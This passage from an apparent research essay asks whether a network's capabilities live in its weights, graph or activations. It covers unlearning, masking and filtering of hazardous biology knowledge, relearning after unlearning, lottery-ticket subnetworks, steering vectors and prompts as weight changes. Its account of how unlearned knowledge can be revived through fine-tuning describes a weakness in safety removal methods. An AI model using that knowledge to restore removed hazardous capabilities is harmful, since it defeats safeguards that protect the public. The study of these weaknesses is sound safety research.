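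Masking shows that developers can influence where a network stores a capability, but it doesn't show where the network would have stored it otherwise. Masking also limited how much biology the network learned. Even before deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. With looser masks, the equivalent reduction in computation was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, compared with 95% for filtering.

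Labelling mistakes hurt the masked models much less than the filtered ones. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage was lower in larger models, but this model was the largest they compared.

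Data filtering is the clearest control because it keeps the knowledge out of the weights, apart from what the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does. They also report that the paper's classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the target text, but only 44% of what it flagged was target text, so the filter discarded over 8% of the training data. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it, so a model can lack certain facts but have the abilities needed to apply them.

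### Stored facts or useful features?

A model can relearn a capability quickly even if the original knowledge is gone. For example, a model that has lost its Korean vocabulary might keep features for Korean grammar, which would help it learn the vocabulary again. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that something useful survived in the bilingual model's weights, but not whether it was the original knowledge or only features that made relearning easier.

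Random facts can distinguish the two possibilities. A feature for handling names or dates can't supply an invented person's birth year, so if training on other people restores it, the year must still have been in the weights. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same names with different random years, make both unlearn the years, and then train both on the same facts about other people. If each copy returned to its own years, the weights must still have contained them after unlearning. If only related features remained, the answers would not depend on which years a copy had learned. Deeb and Roger define removal similarly, by whether the weights would differ if the answer had been different.

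How unrelated text revives knowledge is less clear. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning may leave the old knowledge intact but make the model less likely to express it. Related text can then strengthen the old responses without containing them, because both depend on some of the same parameters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect largely to shared sentence structure. In either case, the practice text could revive a fact it does not contain, so a close match between it and the forgotten text would not by itself show that the practice taught the fact.

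*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) directly examined the weights of networks that had learned logical clauses. After the networks unlearned one clause, training on unrelated clauses could bring it back. During this later training, the weights consistently moved along the same line as they had during unlearning. Random drift would not explain this, so the result favours shared representations as the cause, rather than unlearning having moved the weights so little that almost any further change might undo it. However, we can't tell from the direction of movement whether the shared representations contain the clause itself or only parts from which training can rebuild it.

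For skills and broad subjects, a useful control would be a model that has all the related knowledge but has never learned the target. The model trained on weakly filtered Wikipedia comes close, because it had learned from articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It learned biology only 25 steps sooner than the strictly filtered model, while the unlearned model got there 300 steps sooner. Most of the unlearned model's advantage therefore seems to come from having trained on biology itself, though that training could have left it with biological features as well as facts.

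The distinction may partly disappear for a skill such as multiplication, because the skill consists of operations that work on many different numbers. A network that has kept most of these operations but can't combine them still has part of the skill's causal basis. To find out which part, researchers would have to test the operations separately, for example by checking whether the unlearned model still represents the partial products of a multiplication it gets wrong.

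## Can an explanation in terms of weights be rewritten as one about the graph or the trajectory?

The experiments above treat changes to the weights, the graph and the activations as distinct. But we can often describe the same change in more than one of these ways without altering the network's output. If such a rewrite is always available, asking which description gives the capability's true location may seem pointless. Four of these rewrites are exact, but each holds only under certain conditions.

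### A zero weight is a missing edge

Suppose a unit receives activations of 1, 4 and 1 through edges with weights 2, −1 and 5. If we delete the middle edge, the unit's total input is 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 7. If we keep the edge but set its weight to zero, the total is 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 5 × 1, which is also 7. The unit therefore gets the same input whether we change the graph by deleting the edge or change the parameters by zeroing its weight.

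Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used this equivalence to build image classifiers without training any weights. They froze a network's random weights and searched for a subset of edges that could do the task alone. Their method gives every edge a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring edges in each layer. An edge's score rises when its contribution would push the next unit's input in the direction that reduces the error. The method also updates the scores of edges outside the current subset, so they can return.

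The method selected 30% of the edges in a network with 69 million random weights. The resulting subnetwork correctly classified 73.3% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a standard network with 21.8 million trained weights.

We can say that the search found a good graph, or that it set one extra parameter per weight to 0 or 1. Either way, if 30% of the edges stay, the choice takes about 0.88 bits of information per weight, or 61 million bits in total. The random weights contain no information about photographs, because a random number generator produced them before the search began. Everything the network learned from the images is therefore in the choice of edges.

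Saying that the classifier was hidden in the random network is therefore a little misleading. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. This is possible because subsets of random numbers have many possible sums. If the target weight is 0.58 and the random numbers are 0.7, −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, then keeping 0.7, −0.5 and 0.4 gives 0.6. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so the smallest possible error shrinks quickly. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) uses this idea to show that the random network needs to be only a logarithmic factor wider than the target.

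*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to transformers without normalisation layers. Imitating an arbitrary matrix by cutting edges generally takes two random matrices in a row. Attention already multiplies pairs of matrices, so the proof needs wider attention heads but no extra layers.

These proofs apply to any target network, including one that labels every cat a dog, so the existence of a good subnetwork doesn't show that the random weights are specially responsible for the ability. The hard part is finding the subnetwork. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* notes that this is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no efficient method always works.

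The choice of edges is not enough by itself either. Ramanujan and colleagues note that their subnetworks depend on the particular random weights. They contrast these subnetworks with Gaier and Ha's networks, in which every weight has the same value. Gaier and Ha's networks classify about 92% of handwritten digits correctly, and their performance does not depend on that value. We can describe both kinds of network as graphs, but giving a graph new weights tests how much the graph explains.

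The converse test keeps the weights and changes the edges. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) did this with small random networks that sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. The networks were right 77.7% of the time with 10% of the edges, chosen by Ramanujan and colleagues' method, but only 8.9% of the time, no better than guessing, with a random 10%.

Christopherson and colleagues also use the fact that deleting an edge whose weight is zero doesn't change the network's output. Two graphs with different numbers of edges can therefore give the same output for every input. Their running times may still differ, because software can skip a missing edge but may multiply by a zero weight.

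### A loop is a deeper network

Copying a looped layer into each level of a deeper network doesn't change the computation, as with the networks that learned nested arithmetic. A layer f with weights θ that runs three times computes f(f(f(x; θ); θ); θ), and so do three layers with identical (tied) weights. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness, cites the corresponding argument for recurrent networks, which become ordinary layered networks when we draw each time step as a separate layer.

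We can describe Ng's leaderboard model as a network that repeats a block of seven layers, or as an 87-layer network that stores a second copy of those seven. Under the second description, it has about six billion more parameters than the original model. The change still takes only 12 bits to specify, because the added layers are copies of existing ones.

The looped and unrolled versions give the same outputs until someone changes their weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1.5 and runs twice, for a total factor of 2.25. Raising the shared weight to 1.6 gives 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. In the unrolled network, raising the weight to 1.6 in only one layer gives 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. Further training can therefore make the two networks compute different functions unless it keeps the unrolled network's copies of the weight identical.

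Unrolling also requires a limit on the number of repeats, so no finite stack of layers can replace a loop that may run for any length of time. For example, the one-unit memory described earlier can hold its bit for as long as it runs, but a version unrolled into 100 layers holds it for only 100 steps.

### A steering vector is a bias

A bias is a vector of parameters that a layer adds to its output, whatever the input. An MLP with output bias b adds b to the residual stream at every token position. Replacing b with b + d therefore has the same effect as adding a steering vector d at every position. If the model has no biases, we can treat the missing bias as zero and replace it with d.

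We can also move the change to the next matrix. If that matrix is W, then

W(h + d) = Wh + Wd.

The last term does not depend on h. With W = [1 2] and d = (0, 1), steering adds 2 to the output for every h. (This leaves out the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each component.)

The same reasoning works for part of the attention component. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and the weights in this average add up to 1. If steering shifts each of those vectors by 3, the average also shifts by 3, however the head distributes its attention. For example, with attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average shifts by 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 3.

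Sinii and colleagues tested a rewrite of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at the second-to-last layer made the model better at mathematics but left the last layer's attention patterns largely unchanged. They then trained a new vector, inserted between the last layer's attention and its MLP, and got the same accuracy. In this case, one intervention could replace the other, as predicted from the algebra.

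The trained steering vectors that nearly matched full fine-tuning are therefore equally a change of parameters and a change of trajectory. But a bias acts at every position, so a steering vector can't be rewritten as one if the experimenter steers only some tokens or varies the strength. Sinii and colleagues may have found an example of this difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model always picked its most likely token, adding the word "Step" to the prompt worked better than a last-layer vector that favoured the same word. They suggest that the vector disturbs the rest of the solution because it keeps acting after the first word.

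### A prompt is a weight change for one query

A prompt can also be rewritten as a change of weights, though with a stricter limit. Suppose a user asks a question, either alone or after some context such as worked examples. Attention mixes any context into the vector that enters the MLP. Call this vector a when the question comes alone and a′ when it follows the context, and let W be the MLP's first weight matrix.

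We want a change ΔW that makes the network treat the query alone as it would treat the query with context:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides gives

ΔW a = W(a′ − a).

Many matrices satisfy this equation. To find the smallest, consider one row of ΔW. Its product with a must equal a given number, and the shortest row that achieves this points in the same direction as a, because any component at right angles to a adds length without affecting the product. The smallest solution is therefore

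ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. As a check, multiplying by a gives aᵀa = ‖a‖² on top, which cancels the denominator and leaves W(a′ − a). The formula requires only that a is not zero. The result is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the smallest low-rank updates. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived this formula.

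For example, let W = [1 2], a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). The context has added (0, 1), and W turns this into 2. The squared length of a is 1, so

ΔW = 2 × [1 0] = [2 0].

With the context, the original weights give 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Without it, the changed weights [3 2] give 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. ΔW = [2 5] would also give 3, because the second coordinate of a is zero, so the answer is unique only if we require the smallest change.

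Now suppose the context adds the same (0, 1) to two other queries, and we keep ΔW = [2 0]:

| Query alone | Query with context | Original weights, with context | Changed weights, without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 4 | 6 |

The changed weights are wrong for both new queries. For (0, 1), they give the same answer as the original weights would without context, because the smallest change has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. No other fixed matrix would work for all three queries, because it would have to turn both (1, 0) and (2, 0) into 2, but doubling a matrix's input always doubles its output.

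A bias of 2 would work for all three, because in this example the context always adds the same vector. In a real transformer, the vector that attention adds from the context depends on the query, so a fixed bias or matrix generally can't reproduce a prompt's effect exactly.

In real transformers, the residual stream carries the output of attention around the MLP as well. Dherin and colleagues show that also adding a′ − a to a bias at the end of the block accounts for this path. A prompt can therefore be replaced by a rank-one matrix and a steering vector in every layer, with new values for every query. When they tested the formulas on a 10-layer transformer, the outputs of each block agreed to about one part in a million.

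The conversion saves no computation, since calculating ΔW requires a′, and finding a′ requires running the model with the prompt. Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never performs the weight change. The change is part of a different computation that would have given the same output.

They nevertheless suggest that this equivalence may help explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. The formula alone can't explain this, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that learns nothing from its prompt. Their experiment with a small transformer is more relevant. They gave it examples of a linear function, either in its prompt or as training data for its MLP weights. The weight changes implied by the prompt and those made by training reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that learning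 from a prompt resembles learning by training, at least on this simple task.

It may also be possible to approximate a prompt's effect with a lasting weight change. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact changes for up to 100 queries with the same context, then found the single matrix closest to all of them. As the number of queries grew, the matrix did better on queries outside the set. But they tested it only on a one-layer transformer that predicts the values of linear functions, where a single matrix may work much better than it would in a language model.

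### One transformer for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one particular transformer can compute any computable function, without any change to its weights, if it is given the right finite prompt. The same prompt works for every input to a given function. They therefore call prompting Turing-complete.

The prompt works because it contains a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two endless tapes, whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1. An instruction can move along a tape, write to the current cell, jump to another instruction depending on the cell, or halt. This program reverses a bit:

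1. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

If instruction 4 said "Write 1", the program would output 1 for either input. The transformer would then compute a different function with the same weights.

As it runs the program, the transformer writes down each step. To find a cell's current contents, it uses attention to look back through these steps, counting moves left and right to work out where the machine was at each point. After the machine halts, the transformer writes out the answer. The system needs only 23 kinds of token.

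The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Qiu and colleagues constructed the weights by hand. They do not show that training would produce such a transformer, or that any existing language model works this way.
- Attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring position, or equally to those that tie for first place. Ordinary attention spreads some weight over every position.
- Arithmetic is exact, or at least precise enough for the length of the text. For an input of length n and a computation of t steps, the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of n + t.
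- The transformer can write as much as it needs. A computation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer may take on the order of t log t written steps.

These requirements are hard to meet in practice. In the proof, attention scores can differ by as little as one over the fifth power of the text's length, up to a constant factor. For a text of a million tokens, that difference is about 10⁻³⁰, and telling the scores apart takes around 100 bits of precision. If precision is fixed and the length of the text is limited, no single transformer can compute every computable function.

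The theorem still matters for the claim that capability is in the weights. The hand-built transformer multiplies with one prompt and sorts with another, so its weights can't explain why it does one and not the other. As Qiu and colleagues argue, finite weights can't have memorised infinitely many functions, nor can a finite prompt list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The weights let the transformer run programs, the prompt supplies the program, and the transformer produces the answer only by carrying out the steps.

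It also creates a problem for Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability. Because the definition leaves the choice of prompt open, the hand-built transformer counts as having every computable ability, including ones nobody has written a program for yet. It seems more accurate to say that the transformer has one ability, following programs, and that the user supplies the rest.

The amount of information in each prompt supports this answer. With 23 kinds of token, each token supplies up to 4.5 bits, so a program of 1,000 tokens can supply about 4,500 bits, which specify the method. The single word "To" improved a model's mathematics without supplying a method, so the method must have come from the model. Both prompts change what a model does, but only the single word is evidence of a latent capability.

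### What survives translation?

All these conversions preserve the output under their stated conditions. We can check what else they preserve by comparing how long each change lasts, which inputs it covers, how much information it takes to specify and how much computation it takes to run.

| Change | How long it lasts | Inputs it covers | Bits to specify, at most | Effect on running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
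| Choosing 30% of the edges in a random network | Until someone changes the network | All | 61 million | Lower, if the software skips missing edges |
| Running seven of 80 layers twice | Until someone changes the network | All | 12 | About 9% more per token |
| Adding a steering vector of 4,096 numbers | Until someone removes it | All | 65,536 | Almost none |
| Adding a prompt of ten tokens | While it stays in the text | All queries that follow it | 157 | Ten more tokens to process and attend to |
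| The exact weight change for that prompt | One query | One | 157, given the model and the query | At least the cost of processing the prompt |

The last two rows have the same output for one query but differ in how long they last and what they cover. If the prompt is removed and the changed weights are kept, the model will usually answer the next query differently than it would have with the prompt. Across the four columns, converting a steering vector into a bias loses only the ability to switch it on and off at particular tokens. Describing the vector as a parameter therefore loses much less than describing a prompt as one.

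Rewriting an explanation in other terms preserves the amount of information it needs only if we measure that amount by the shortest description. If W has 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, the rank-one change consists of a column of 16,384 numbers and a row of 4,096. Writing them out at 16 bits each takes 327,680 bits, about 2,000 times as many as the prompt takes. But anyone with the model, the query and the prompt can calculate these numbers from a short formula, so they contain no additional information.

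The amount of computation can stay the same even when the description of a model changes completely. The looped and unrolled versions of Ng's model both apply 87 layers per token. The unrolled version takes more storage, but its extra parameters do not replace any of the extra computation.

### Is location a matter of convention?

A conventionalist would say that where a capability resides depends on what we choose to hold fixed and for how long. Balduzzi gives the main premise of this view, although he applies it to models of conscious systems rather than to capabilities. He argues that physically there is only state, since both cells and chips change continually. A variable acts as a parameter over a given period to the extent that it stays stable during that period. Synapse strengths, for example, are parameters over milliseconds but part of the state over a lifetime.

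The same is true of artificial networks. Their weights change during training, and we can describe their path through the space of possible weights as a trajectory. If a company puts the same instructions at the start of every conversation, those instructions are as stable as the weights for anyone who uses the product. A conventionalist concludes that "the capability is in the weights" means little more than that we have chosen to treat the weights as fixed. Harding and Sharadin's view that the boundary of a model is largely conventional lends some support to this conclusion.

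The strongest reply is that once we choose a period, such as a single conversation or a year of use, it is a matter of fact which variables stayed the same and whether the ability stayed with them. Balduzzi's own definition makes being a parameter depend on how stable a variable is, which we can measure. We can also run tests, such as clearing the text and asking again, trying a new query, or putting new random weights into the same graph. People who disagree about the word "parameter" should still predict the same results from these tests.

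The four conversions support the reply more than the conventionalist's view. Each is exact only under conditions that an experiment can check, such as a fixed number of loops, the same steering at every token or a single query. When those conditions fail, the two descriptions make different predictions, and at most one is right. The conventionalist has a stronger case where every condition holds, as with a steering vector that is always on, or an edge that is missing in one description and has zero weight in the other.

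The company's fixed instructions fall between these cases. They may look just like fine-tuning to a user who can't remove them, because they last as long and apply to every question. But the company can delete them in a moment. Until it does, they take up room in the text, and the model has to attend to them whenever it writes a token.
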